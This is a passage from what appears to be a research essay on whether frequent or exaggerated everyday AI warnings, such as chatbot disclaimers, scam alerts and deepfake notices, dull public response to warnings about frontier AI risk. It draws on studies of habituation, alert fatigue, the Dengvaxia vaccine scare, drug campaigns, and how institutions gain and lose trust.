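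A follow-up with almost the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and a brain-scanning study. It reports that designers can reduce the carry-over by making warnings look different or require a different response. It also argues that the carry-over can affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification, because habituation is unconscious.

This is the closest laboratory parallel to the worry about AI warnings, and it suggests that everyday warnings could do harm without being exaggerated. The notifications about Batman were accurate and contained no claims of danger.

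But AI warnings differ from the notifications in the experiment in several ways. The participants dismissed 14 boxes in about five minutes, whereas someone may go weeks between alerts about cloned voices, which leaves time for attention to recover. The participants were also making a quick decision about a box that blocked the next picture. Somebody who hears Dario Amodei warn about swarms of AI agents has nothing to click and can think about the warning later. Most importantly, the location request copied the notifications' shape, position and buttons, while a bank's email about scam calls looks very different from a television interview with the head of an AI company.

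Vance and colleagues describe an earlier online experiment in which researchers got people used to a message box and then changed what it said. Only 14% immediately noticed the change. News headlines beginning "Experts warn AI could…" also look alike, so someone who has skimmed 30 of them about AI scams might skim one about losing control of AI in the same way. These experiments didn't test that, and a reader who skims a headline can still hear the news from a friend.

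### Too many messages to remember

Official messages come much less often than pop-up boxes. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013) studied messages to 528 doctors, pharmacists, vets and other health workers around Seattle. Every three months, the researchers sent most of these workers a message about a real public health matter, then phoned them five to ten days later to ask what it was about. They compared the answers with the number of other messages each person had been getting from the local health department.

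For each additional message people received per week, their odds of remembering the study message were 41% lower. If 60% of people would otherwise have remembered it, about 47% would with one more message a week (margin of error 37% to 57%). Recall was highest (75%) for a study message sent when subscribers to the department's email lists were getting one other message every three weeks, and lowest (53%) for one sent when they were getting slightly more than one a week.

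A busy doctor might easily get a hundred emails a day, so one message a week seems unlikely to exhaust anyone's attention. The result may have more to do with confusion. A doctor who has had three messages from the same department may remember them all vaguely and be unsure which was which. The interviewers also asked about a topic that no message had covered, and 28% of those who recalled the real topic only after a prompt "remembered" the invented one as well.

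Baseman and colleagues didn't control how many other messages people got. Only 24% of the health workers subscribed to the department's lists, so the comparison was largely between subscribers and everyone else. Subscribers presumably care more about public health news, which should have helped them remember it, so the true effect could be larger. The two groups may also differ in other ways. And people who forgot a message may still have acted on it when it arrived.

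The evidence that people ignore warnings is stronger in hospitals and doctors' offices. Baseman's team cites research in which doctors overrode more than 90% of computer drug-safety alerts without looking at them. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so habituation is only part of the explanation.

### Wolves and puppies

People may also ignore a true warning because it gives them too little information. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, imagine a village that sounds the same alarm for wolves and puppies. Puppies sometimes bite, so the alarm is never false. But puppies are much more common than wolves, so people soon learn to ignore the alarm.

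Roulston and Smith's example of a village shows why this is reasonable. The villagers lose $60 of work if they run up the hill and $600 of sheep if they ignore a wolf. Suppose every alarm is true, but 49 out of 50 are for puppies. The chance of a wolf is then only 2%, so staying at home costs an average of $12 per alarm. The villagers should stay at home even if they pay full attention to every alarm. Unlike habituation, this problem would disappear at once if the boy had one word for wolves and another for puppies.

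Robinson and colleagues' main example is California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or harm reproduction, and by 2018 its list had more than 800 chemicals. The law requires a cancer warning when exposure over a 70-year lifetime would give a person a 1 in 100,000 chance of developing the disease. Smoking is more than 10,000 times as dangerous as that. Until 2018, the standard label read only that the product contained "a chemical known to the state of California to cause cancer".

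The labels were also inconsistent. Natural carcinogens in peanuts were exempt, in deference to California's farmers, and bottles of wine needed no special label. McDonald's had to post a notice about acrylamide, which forms when potatoes are fried or baked, but a customer who baked potatoes at home would create much the same risk without any notice.

Viscusi had asked people in Illinois how they would interpret such a label on a box of cereal, with their own state's name in place of California's. Sixty-nine percent thought the label described a risk equal to the one in the 1966 warning on cigarette packets. On a scale of risks, 35% placed the cereal between one packet of cigarettes and five.

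The people in Illinois had not lived with the labels for years, so this result may not contradict the idea that people ignore them. The survey shows how alarming the label is to someone who stops to read it, but not how many Californians still do. Robinson and colleagues don't measure that either, and they call it "reasonable to speculate" that each additional warning makes people pay less attention to earlier ones. Proposition 65 is therefore good evidence that a label can badly misstate the size of a risk, but only a plausible example of warnings losing their effect through repetition.

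Whether or not shoppers read the labels, companies did change some products, including the correction fluid Liquid Paper, to avoid having to carry one.

Warnings of catastrophe can also fail to distinguish severe risks from milder ones. Robinson and colleagues complain that groups that issue warnings hardly ever call a risk moderate. When they wrote, the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to show how close the world is to disaster, had not been further than ten minutes from midnight since 1998. The Bulletin could reply that the danger has been high all that time, but a clock that is always close to midnight has little room to show that the danger has grown.

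"AI risk" covers an even wider range than "known to cause cancer". People use it for a chatbot's wrong answer about a train time and for the end of human control over AI. Someone who has mostly heard the phrase applied to small problems could reasonably assume that the next "AI risk" is small too. Everyday warnings seem more likely to weaken serious ones this way than through habituation, because this requires only that the two kinds share a name.

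### "AI can make mistakes"

The AI warning that people see most often is probably the line that tells chatbot users the AI can make mistakes. This frequent warning is true, but it hardly ever changes, which creates the conditions for habituation, and it appears next to good and bad answers alike, which is the wolf-or-puppy problem.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this kind of disclaimer with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 people. A fifth of them saw only a generic disclaimer. The others first read cards about the risks of *large language models*, the technology behind chatbots. Some cards described the risks in general, and others applied them to health. Half of the people who got cards also read about how the models work and why that leads to errors. Everyone then went through the same five simulated chats, on subjects such as diabetes,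 arthritis and loneliness.

The cards lowered people's trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations. This means that about two thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted chatbots more than the average person who read the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Without any cards, trust was highest among the people who understood the technology least, so there was a good case for lowering their trust.

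But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence was higher among people who already knew a fair amount about AI, and lower among those who don't much enjoy analytical thinking. People still preferred chatbots to a web search for emotional companionship, whatever they had read.

Lowering trust without improving judgement can do harm, as American advice about fish illustrates. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration told women who were or might become pregnant to avoid a few kinds of high-mercury fish. Robinson and colleagues describe research which found that at-risk households cut back on all seafood, including the kinds that are good for unborn children. The researchers estimated that this cost each household about $30 in lost health, while following the advice correctly would have gained it $587.

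Zhou's experiment also doesn't show that better wording prevents habituation, because each person read the cards only once. The website made people wait five seconds at each card, rate its importance and say whether they already knew the information. People who saw only the disclaimer did none of this, so making people stop and think may have caused some of the effect. A company could require these steps when someone opens an account, but users who had to repeat them before every question would soon click through as fast as the people in the study that involved sorting pictures of Batman.

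A spoken warning that tells people what to do may also work, at least the first time. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had 32 people ask simulated voice assistants about medicines. Those who heard a warning not to act before talking to a doctor were much more likely to say they would contact one. This result doesn't show whether the warning would still work after people had heard it many times.

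There is little direct evidence that people have stopped noticing chatbot disclaimers. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that they have, but it is an exploratory study of 52 people, and the claim rests on a difference between 3.11 and 3.12 on a five-point scale.

Even if people no longer notice the disclaimers, a warning about losing control of AI looks nothing like them. The disclaimers are more likely to dull people's response to similar small grey text, such as a chatbot's warning that it may be wrong about a dose of medicine.

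### Fewer, more varied and more distinct

Anthony Vance, who led the computer-security studies, recommends showing people as few warnings as possible and giving the warnings some visual novelty, according to Bolkan (2018), in *Research*. Showing fewer is the safer remedy, because the benefits of novelty don't last. Students whose app warnings kept changing saw 16 different designs, but the rate at which they rejected forbidden apps still fell by 11 percentage points in three weeks.

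Changing how warnings look to hold people's attention can also make serious warnings harder to distinguish. If a company uses red boxes, sirens and animation for minor problems, it will have no distinctive design left for a terrible one. It would do better to vary the minor warnings modestly and keep one unmistakable design for the worst dangers. Different words would also help, so that "AI risk" doesn't cover both a wrong train time and a catastrophe. Officials who warn about floods and storms already use separate alert levels for a similar reason.

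Making warnings more accurate would not cure habituation, because accuracy changes what people believe, and habituated people may already believe the warnings. The students in the app store never learned that a warning was false, and they still considered the forbidden permissions alarming after three weeks of accepting them. Accuracy helps mainly when it leads to fewer warnings, as it would if a hospital removed the drug alerts that don't apply to the patient. If a bank replaced ten exaggerated emails about voice cloning with ten accurate ones, its customers would probably go on deleting them, so the bank would do better to send only two.

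## Does disbelief in one warning spread to other warnings?

Habituation spreads mainly between warnings that look alike, but disbelief could spread between any warnings that the listener thinks have something in common. A man who decides that the FTC exaggerated the danger of cloned voices might also doubt later warnings from the FTC, later warnings from anyone about AI, or later warnings from the authorities about anything.

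### What two warnings can share

The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| What the two warnings share | Example | Does the main claim need this kind of spillover? |
|---|---|---|
| The source, but not the hazard | The FTC exaggerates voice cloning, then warns about loss of control | Only where one body gives both kinds of warning |
| The hazard, but not the source | McAfee exaggerates voice cloning, then the FBI warns about it | No |
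| Only the broad subject of AI | The FTC exaggerates voice cloning, then Dario Amodei warns about swarms of agents | Yes |
| Nothing except being a warning | A man who is fed up with scam alerts ignores a flood warning | No, though it would have the same result |

Everyday AI warnings and frontier-risk warnings usually come from different people and describe different dangers, so disbelief specific to AI warnings has to spread through their shared subject. A general distrust of all warnings would also hurt frontier-risk warnings, but in that case an exaggerated AI scam alert would hurt them no more than an exaggerated storm warning, and the problem would have little to do with AI.

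When one warning about AI turns out to be exaggerated, people have some reason to doubt other warnings about AI, but a shared subject is only a weak reason. Someone who learns that voice cloning in 2023 needed a decent sample of audio, not just three seconds, has learned that AI was less capable than people said. She could reasonably lower her estimate of what other AI systems can do a little. But she has learned almost nothing about Amodei's honesty, and she can easily correct her view of AI by using it.

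### Doubting what is real

The experiments closest to everyday AI warnings are about deepfakes. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes a 2020 experiment in which 1,396 people watched a video of an actor playing a politician. The politician wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half of the people saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also read a warning above the clip that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

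Afterwards, everyone used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but the warning didn't help people tell the videos apart.

In a second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. People who had read the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

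Such doubt can hurt people. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Video experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". Politicians can also take advantage of the doubt. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports that public figures can gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake.

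The experiments probably overstate the effect of a single warning in ordinary life, because people read it directly above the clip and answered questions soon afterwards. Ternovski and colleagues caution that other ways of teaching people about deepfakes may not have this effect. Their warning was short and alarming and gave no advice on how to spot a fake. Another researcher describes, in an article carried by The Conway Daily Sun, a study in which written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes.

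Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found a similar problem with written claims. They recruited 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong and showed most of them two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts were fact-checks, tips for spotting fake or biased news, or news stories about misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

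In the United States, five of the six versions of the posts lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also lowered belief in the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four of the six lowered belief in the true statements by similar amounts, but only the fact-checks clearly lowered belief in the false ones. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger.

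The American fact-checks still did more good than harm, because they improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones. News stories about misinformation did not improve this ability, even when they added that misinformation was not widespread. Both the good and bad effects had disappeared when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that the design of such studies may create some of the scepticism. For example, people who see mostly false items may start to doubt everything. That doesn't explain the results of Hoes and colleagues, whose participants judged more true statements than false ones. But anyone asked to judge five statements just after reading about misinformation will probably expect a trick.

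The wording of a warning also matters. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024), 1,200 people saw imitation Google results for questions about Covid-19 on which medical sources disagreed, such as whether to wear two masks. Some saw a banner that Google uses, which says that the results are changing quickly. Others saw a banner with the same small print, but its main message said that the sources' reputations were unknown.

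People who saw no banner rated the trustworthiness of the accurate results at an average of 2.72 out of 5. The banner about reputations lowered this to 2.47, while Google's banner made no difference. The people who lost trust had reason to, because the researchers had deliberately attached the names of obscure websites to the results. Too few people rated the false results to show whether the banner about reputations also made those results less believable, as intended.

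### They believed the warnings

In all these experiments, people became more doubtful about a video, a statement or a search result, not about a later warning. They doubted the content because they believed the warning they were given. Anyone who thought the deepfake warning was nonsense would have had no reason to suspect Romney's video.

These experiments are poor evidence for the main claim, which is about people who reject one warning and then reject another. They show that people who accept a warning can apply it too broadly. Someone who has just read about deepfakes might see a real clip of Amodei describing swarms of agents and assume it is fake. But they could look up the speech in a newspaper, learn that it was real, and then believe his warning.

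Hoes and colleagues measured something closer to general distrust by asking people how much they trusted journalists, scientists, fact-checkers, traditional media, professors, social media and the government. Most of the posts made no significant difference to trust in any of them. People can apparently become warier of what they read without losing trust in the institutions that inform them. However, the posts didn't reveal that scientists or the government had exaggerated a danger, and learning that would probably damage trust more.

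### A false warning beside accurate information

In the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, people disbelieved a warning about Covid-19 vaccines. The 998 participants saw ten search results about whether the vaccines were safe for children. For most participants, one of the top three results was a social media post with an extreme claim that the vaccines were dangerous. The other results came from established medical websites.

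People rated the false warnings 1.70 points lower than the accurate results on the five-point scale, but seeing a false warning did not lower their trust in the accurate results around it. The outcome was the same in the second experiment, which showed the same text under the names of unfamiliar websites, and in the third, which tested the banners with new questions and new false claims. So people could reject an exaggerated warning from one source without losing trust in other sources on the same subject.

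This is encouraging for frontier-risk warnings, but there are two reasons for caution. The medical websites said the vaccines were safe, so participants who rejected the scare had a reason to believe them, which could have hidden some loss of trust. The false claims were also blatant, and 85% of participants supported vaccination. An inflated alert from a government agency would be harder to dismiss.

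People may also sort sources into groups and distrust a whole group at once. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, asked 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter to rate eight posts, half of them false. The false posts had either no label or a warning label from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four kinds of label lowered trust in the false posts.

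Among people who distrusted news organisations, though, labels from fact-checkers, the platform and other users had less effect, while labels from the AI tool worked best. These people had no obvious reason to blame fact-checkers, let alone other Facebook users, for journalists' failings. They seem to have seen the AI tool as an outsider.

Horne assigned the labels at random but could not assign distrust of the media, so something else about people who distrust the media may explain the result. If distrust does spread within groups of sources, its effect on frontier-risk warnings depends on which sources people group together. A woman who thinks officials exaggerate may still listen to a researcher who has resigned from an AI company, but if she sees officials, companies and researchers all as people who keep talking about AI, she may listen to none of them.

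### The cannabis story

A story about drug education closely resembles the main claim. A school tells teenagers that cannabis will ruin their lives. One of them tries it, nothing terrible happens, and she concludes that the adults must have lied about heroin too. Both warnings come from the same source but concern different hazards.

Leafly's *Do Anti-Drug Campaigns Actually Work?* gives a similar account from personal experience. The writer found much of the information from the war on drugs "wildly off-base" and came to dismiss adults' warnings in general. Leafly is a cannabis trade site, so its readers will welcome the claim that the warnings were exaggerated. The article also describes research on an American campaign that cost nearly a billion dollars. The research found that young people who saw the advertisements were 4% more likely to use intoxicants.

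That research doesn't test whether disbelief in warnings about one drug spread to warnings about others. Figures on drug use can't show this, because a teenager can believe every warning about a drug and still take it. Leafly itself also gives a rival explanation, that so many advertisements made drug use seem common.

A survey of young Australian adults comes closer to answering this question. *Believability of messages about cannabis, cocaine and heroin* (2004) compares people who had never tried cannabis, people who used it, and people who had tried it and stopped. Users found strong warnings about cannabis only slightly believable, and they believed warnings about cocaine less than non-users did. But all three groups found warnings about heroin very believable.

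If the users had decided that the authorities lie about drugs, they should have doubted the heroin warnings too, but their disbelief spread to cocaine at most.

Even the cocaine result may not be spillover. People who already distrust drug warnings are more likely to start using cannabis, so the distrust may have come first. Users also have a motive to dismiss drug warnings, because believing them would make their own habit uncomfortable. A related study, *Believability of anti-drug advertising as a function of marijuana usage experience*, used this idea to predict that users would be more sceptical than non-users of warnings about other drugs as well. The results supported its predictions for many of the messages tested. Both studies compared people by their cannabis use, so they can't show what would have happened if the cannabis warnings had been milder.

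People who had given up cannabis could compare the warnings with their own experience, yet they believed the cannabis warnings even more than people who had never tried the drug did. So trying cannabis didn't automatically persuade people that the authorities had lied. Those who quit may have had bad experiences with it, or believing the warnings may have helped them feel that they had been right to stop.

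British schoolchildren also distinguish between drugs. In surveys by SHEU, a research group that questions pupils about their health, around 34% of older pupils considered cannabis "always unsafe", compared with up to 60% for heroin. Some of the remaining pupils may have answered that they knew nothing about the drug.

There is therefore only weak evidence that exaggerated cannabis warnings reduced belief in warnings about harder drugs. But the heroin result offers little reassurance about AI warnings, because people know what heroin does from the news, films and sometimes a neighbour, and don't depend on what schools tell them. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, so frontier-risk warnings may be more like the cocaine warnings, which people who knew less about the drug had to take on trust.

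### The dengue vaccine

There is much better evidence that in the Philippines, distrust of one vaccine spread to other vaccines. In 2016 the country began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease dengue. In November 2017 its manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in children who had not had the disease before vaccination.

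By then, more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* estimates that 80–85% of children in the programme's age group had already had dengue. If so, the vaccine endangered roughly 125,000 to 165,000 of the vaccinated children. But the public and the media widely blamed it for severe cases and deaths among all vaccinated children, including those who had already had dengue.

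*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compared surveys about vaccines in general from before and after the announcement. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% to 32%.

Those figures leave out people who agreed but not strongly. *An Assessment of the Expanded Program on Immunization (EPI) in the Philippines* (Ulep and Uy, 2022) counts everyone who agreed, and shows a smaller fall followed by a recovery. The 2022 figure below comes from the Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines*.

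| When | Filipinos who agreed that vaccines are safe |
|---|---|
| Late 2015 | 98% |
| Early 2018 | 66% |
| Late 2018 | 76% |
| Late 2019 | 88% |
| 2022 | 83% |

Surveys can't show what Filipinos would have thought without the scare. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* reports that confidence also fell sharply in Indonesia between 2015 and 2018, so Dengvaxia may not account for all of the Philippine decline. Still, confidence in the Philippines fell 32 points around the time of a national scandal and regained much of that loss within two years, which is hard to explain without the scare.

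The effect on parents' behaviour is less clear. The share of children who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus fell from 72% in 2017 to 65% in 2018. But coverage of the basic childhood vaccines had already fallen to 65% in 2014, before the dengue programme began. In 2015, almost everyone still thought vaccines were safe. The country also had more measles cases in 2014 than in 2019.

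Ulep and Uy conclude that coverage was low mainly because clinics kept running out of vaccines. The Philippine Department of Health paid for their study, but the funding probably didn't bias that conclusion, since they blame poor planning and supply in the department's own programme. *Bridging the Gap*, a study of vaccination in Cambodia and the Philippines, describes the Philippine decline since 2017 as slight.

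Distrust from the Dengvaxia scare may have spread to Covid-19 vaccines, which did not exist when the scare began. According to the *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit*, the Singapore doctor Hoe Nam Leong told the meeting that hesitancy over Dengvaxia had reduced Covid-19 vaccination in the Philippines and several neighbouring countries. That is one speaker's judgement, and testing it would require a comparison with similar countries that had no scare.

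The Dengvaxia case is strong evidence that distrust can spread within a broad subject, but it began with a false reassurance, the opposite of an exaggerated warning. The authorities had told parents that the vaccine was safe when it was dangerous for some children. Parents who then doubted the measles vaccine were doubting a reassurance, and they became more worried as a result. In a comparable AI scandal, officials would promise that a chatbot was safe for children and turn out to be wrong. People would then probably be more willing to believe frightening claims about AI.

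### When concern spreads instead

Sanofi's announcement was also a warning, and a true one. It was about one vaccine and one group of children, but people became worried about vaccines in general. Similarly, the deepfake warning made people suspicious of genuine videos, and American advice about a few kinds of fish led households to cut back on all seafood. In each case, people believed the warning but couldn't easily tell what was dangerous from what was safe.

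Most people would find it just as hard to tell dangerous AI systems from safe ones. Few could explain how a voice-cloning tool differs from an agent that might seize part of the internet. A credible scam alert could therefore make people more worried about AI in general, including its most advanced forms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about AI catastrophe did not reduce concern about AI's immediate harms. This is some evidence that the two concerns don't compete, though they did not test whether warnings about immediate harms affect concern about catastrophe.

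People who worry more about AI don't necessarily respond sensibly. A grandmother frightened by a voice-cloning story may stop using a chatbot that helps her read her letters, which wouldn't make her or anyone else safer from a swarm of AI agents.

### Which one is more likely

Whether disbelief or concern spreads depends first on whether people find the original warning convincing. If they do, the evidence from vaccines and deepfakes suggests that concern will spread. Disbelief can spread only if people notice that the warning was wrong, which is hard with a scam alert.

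Whether disbelief spreads also depends on how much people know about the second danger from other sources. The Australian cannabis users still believed the warnings about heroin, perhaps because they had other reasons to fear it. Frontier-risk warnings are vulnerable because most people have few other sources of information about those risks. The warnings will become less vulnerable if people can see for themselves what advanced AI systems do, or if researchers with no connection to the company confirm its findings.

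A small spillover probably won't last unless something keeps reminding people of it. The effects that Hoes and colleagues found in the United States disappeared within a week. In the Philippines, where politicians spent months publicly shaming officials and scientists, confidence was still below its 2015 level in 2022. Larson and colleagues note that other countries simply adjusted their guidance on the same vaccine. A single exaggerated scam alert is more like the Facebook posts than the Philippine scandal.

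Disbelief should spread most easily when the same people give both warnings, as AI companies do. They tell customers that chatbots make mistakes and that criminals misuse their products, and they warn governments about catastrophe. If a company knowingly exaggerated one of the smaller dangers to sell a safety product, people would have good reason to ask whether it had exaggerated the larger one.

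## What makes people believe or dismiss an institution's warnings?

Few people can check a warning about advanced AI for themselves, so most have to judge whoever gives it. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) sorts the qualities that researchers have linked to trust into three groups: whether a source seems to know the subject, to care about the public's safety and to be open about what it knows. Doctors do well on all three. People think company representatives know the subject too, but doubt that they put the public first or tell the whole truth.

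### Competence and motives

In *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) tested whether a source's record and its values matter separately. They asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and taking heroin. Each student got advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser was typically off by about 5% and the other by about 20%. The students saw the true risk after each of their first 16 estimates, but not after the next 16.

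The students relied more on the adviser with the better record. They also relied more on an adviser who shared their views on, for example, whether money matters more than most things, and this was true whether the adviser's figures were good or bad. So someone who thinks AI companies care only about money will probably discount their warnings somewhat, even if the warnings have been accurate.

A source can also be honest and expert but still biased. *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) treats bias as separate from dishonesty. Wallace gave Courthouse News the example of a grandmother who says her grandson is the best soccer player around. People don't believe her, though they don't think she is lying. A researcher who has spent ten years studying how AI could go wrong may be in the same position.

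### Mistakes and lies

An honest mistake mainly damages a source's reputation for competence, and usually only slightly. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain that people tend to excuse a single failure because they know capable workers sometimes fail. But they assume that honest people never cheat, so they judge someone to be dishonest after a single dishonest act.

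This is roughly how a sensible listener should reason. In the earlier example of three failed warnings, the first failure lowered her belief that the source was careful from 80% to 60%. Suppose she is also 80% sure that the source is honest. She thinks an honest source knowingly exaggerates 1 warning in 100, and a dishonest source exaggerates 30 in 100. If she catches the source knowingly exaggerating once, her belief in its honesty should fall from 80% to 12%.

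In two experiments on repairing trust, Kim and colleagues also found that apologising worked better after a failure of competence, while denial worked better after an accusation of dishonesty. But if evidence of guilt came out later, apologising worked better than denial. An agency that knowingly exaggerated therefore has no good option, because confessing confirms its dishonesty and denial works only until evidence comes out. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, said in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that trust is "very difficult to repair" once people blame a breach on someone's integrity. The experiments were about people with little history together, so a weather service with decades of good forecasts might get more benefit of the doubt.

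Listeners often have to guess why a warning failed. Some people in the American tornado survey thought forecasters had lied about storms that never arrived. Listeners are more likely to suspect dishonesty if the source has something to sell. McAfee's researchers may have sincerely believed their claim about three seconds of audio, but the company sells identity monitoring, so a disappointed customer could easily take the claim for a sales trick, whereas the same claim from the FTC would look like an honest mistake.

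### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust builds slowly but a single mistake can destroy it "in an instant". If he is right, one badly exaggerated scam alert could destroy the trust built by years of good advice.

His evidence came from an experiment in which people read 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust, by up to seven points in either direction. Eiser and White reanalysed the ratings and found that bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, while good news raised it by 3.07. Statements about falsified records and drunk employees were among those that lowered trust the most. The statement that raised it the most was that a local board had the power to close the plant.

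So the average piece of bad news counted for about one and a half times as much as the average piece of good news. That difference is real, but far too small to show that trust can be destroyed in an instant. People also rated the statements one at a time, so their ratings don't show how their trust would change if they lived near the plant for ten years.

Later researchers suspected that bad news had such a large effect partly because many people already disliked nuclear power. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people who distrusted the nuclear or food industry had less trust than others whether the news was bad or good. When Eiser and White told people about similar events at a pharmaceutical company, which people viewed less negatively than nuclear power, good news changed trust more than bad news did.

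Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food for *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004). People with firm views interpreted events to fit those views, but bad news affected undecided people more than good news did. This matters for frontier-risk warnings because many of the people they are meant to persuade are also undecided.

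It also matters whether the news is about one event or a lasting policy. Eiser and White tested this with 36 people and a scale of up to three points.

| News about the nuclear plant | Good news raised trust by | Bad news lowered trust by |
|---|---|---|
| A single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| A lasting policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |

A good policy raised trust as much as a bad policy lowered it, but a single good deed raised it little. An agency that had exaggerated would therefore probably regain more trust by adopting a policy, such as publishing the evidence behind every warning, than by getting its next warning right.

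Even a disaster may change people's minds less than Slovic's claim suggests. Eiser surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

### False alarms that raise trust

Eiser and White also asked 64 people how eight events at a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. In each event, the managers had correctly spotted a danger, missed one, mistaken a safe situation for a dangerous one, or correctly judged that all was well, and had either told the public or kept quiet.

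*Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) found that trust rose after a false alarm that managers were open about, a result it calls a "False Alarm Effect". In that example, managers shut the plant and warned residents, and the cause turned out to be a faulty warning system. Trust rose even more than when managers openly reported a real danger. Only a missed danger that managers had hidden badly damaged trust. The damage was much smaller when managers admitted ignoring signs of corrosion that led to a toxic leak.

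White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, combined seven studies and found that trust depended on whether people thought the managers could tell danger from safety, were cautious when unsure, and were open with the public. These three judgements explained 43% of the differences in trust.

The false alarm effect seems to contradict Breznitz's experiments, in which every cancelled shock lowered trust in the warnings. The results may differ because Breznitz's subjects had been waiting for pain, whereas Eiser and White's readers had lost nothing. A resident who had been evacuated to a sports hall for the night might be less impressed by the managers' caution. The readers also judged single events, and people may stop believing warnings only after several false alarms, as the villagers do in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf.

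### Eruptions and floods

Missed events usually cost more than false alarms. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) ran a forecasting model on old earthquake recordings from several volcanoes to see what would have happened if officials had acted on its forecasts. For the New Zealand volcano Whakaari, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes losses of $20 million. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms.

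At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the model would have given 40 false alarms and still cut losses by about 90%. But Ardid and colleagues assumed that people would stay off the mountain every time they were told to. If hikers had started ignoring closures after the thirtieth, that reduction in losses could have disappeared.

The same asymmetry appears in how people remember real crises. In 1976 the authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people from around La Soufrière, a volcano on Guadeloupe, but the major eruption they feared never came. In 1985 Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia erupted, and mudflows killed more than 20,000 people, most of them in a town that wasn't evacuated in time. Ardid and colleagues report that the Guadeloupe evacuation was later judged justified, while the failure to warn in Colombia brought lasting criticism. (Their paper wrongly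 puts the evacuation on Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of the same name, and the Colombian disaster in 1975.) That later approval doesn't show that the evacuated families would have left as readily a second time.

Forecasters can also be blamed for warning too often and too late in the same disaster. In October 2018, floods killed 15 people in the Aude department of southern France. The weather service had issued an orange alert, its second-highest level, but didn't raise it to red until several towns were under water. An official complained afterwards that orange alerts were so common that people ignored them, and that the red alert had come too late. Adam (2020), in *VigiFlood*, blames a loss of trust after too many false alarms. Yet the department had received three earlier orange alerts for rain and floods that year, which doesn't seem like many.

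### Swine flu, 1976

People forgive false alarms most easily when the precaution is harmless. The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows what can happen when the precaution itself does harm.

In February 1976, doctors found what looked like a swine flu virus in patients at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had just warned in the New York Times that a pandemic might be coming. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, got the vaccine. But no pandemic came, and Kilbourne recalls in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that nobody found any cases outside Fort Dix in the following months.

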